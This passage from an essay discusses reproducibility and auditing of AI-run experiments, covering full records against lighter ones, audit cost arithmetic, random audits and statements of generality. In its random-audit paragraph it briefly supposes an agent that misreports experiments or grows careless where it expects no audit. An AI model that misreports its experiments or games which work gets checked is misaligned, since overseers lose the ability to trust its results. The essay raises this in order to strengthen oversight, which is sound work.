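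Blind rebuilds are much better at finding gaps than at proving that none remain. A single disagreement between two careful rebuilders can reveal a choice the text leaves open, and the authors can fix it with one sentence. The test also finds more gaps if each rebuilder must list every choice it made without guidance. Suppose a rebuilder has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the text doesn't cover evasive answers. Five independent rebuilders would all miss this only about 3 per cent of the time, even if all five counted the answers correctly.

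### Full records and lighter ones

The strongest reason to keep a full record of every AI-run experiment is that nobody can recreate the record later, since the agent usually has no memory of the session and the company may have withdrawn the model. It is also hard to predict which experiments will matter. A small exploratory test that an agent ran in March might become part of the case for releasing a model in September. Text takes little storage and the scaffold can save it automatically, so keeping a full record adds little work compared with what the cancer biology laboratories would have needed to document every dish.

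Full records have drawbacks, most of which arise after the experiment is over. Logs may contain personal data, trade secrets or, in a study of dangerous requests, instructions that nobody should publish. Someone also has to read them. Infobae reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to go through the summaries, about 40 pages in all, of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. AI systems can already produce research faster than specialists can examine it, and longer records would make that problem worse if every reader had to read them.

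These costs are a reason to check fewer experiments thoroughly, but not to save less information. Developers could keep the full record of every experiment, publish a short description of most, and have outsiders examine the full record when an important decision depends on the result. If an agent is comparing 160 training methods to find a few worth pursuing, a mistake about one of them does little harm. If a developer plans to release a model because harmful replies fell to 5 per cent, someone outside the team that ran the test should check the full record first.

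A rough calculation can help decide when a full audit is worth its cost. Suppose an audit costs $5,000, one experiment in ten has a serious fault, and the audit finds 74 per cent of these faults. On average, the developer would pay for about 13.5 audits, or $68,000, to find one fault. Auditing is then worthwhile if acting on a faulty result would do more than $68,000 of damage. For most exploratory experiments it wouldn't, but for the release of a widely used model it easily could. The damage estimate also needs to include harm to the public, which the developer may not have to pay for.

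Under a lighter rule, an agent or developer who can tell which experiments will be audited may be careless with the others. Random audits reduce this risk. If auditors pick one experiment in 20 at random and an agent has misreported 40, the chance that they pick at least one of the 40 is about 87 per cent. Every experiment's record must already exist when the auditors choose, which is another reason to save everything.

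Another objection to exact detail is that if a description fixes every setting, other teams may copy the experiment when they should be testing whether its finding holds more widely. A developer mostly wants to know whether a training method works on other models and on questions that nobody has written yet. A hundred perfect reruns of the container, with the same small model and the same 200 questions, wouldn't answer that, and they might make people overconfident.

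The objection is right about what reruns can establish, but a team that wants to vary an experiment still benefits from knowing the original details. Suppose the team tries the training method on a larger model and deception doesn't fall. If it has the full record, it can confirm the first result on the small model, then change the model, the questions and the grader one at a time until the effect disappears. Without the record, it can't tell whether the method fails on larger models or whether it accidentally trained this one differently.

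A list of every setting does little to help the team decide which ones to vary. The statement of constraints on generality that Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed for psychology would help here. In it, the agent or the person supervising it would say which models and questions the claim is meant to cover, and which details they expect to matter. Mathematicians already state the conditions under which a theorem holds. An experimenter can only guess at such conditions, but a guess made in advance gives the next team something definite to test.
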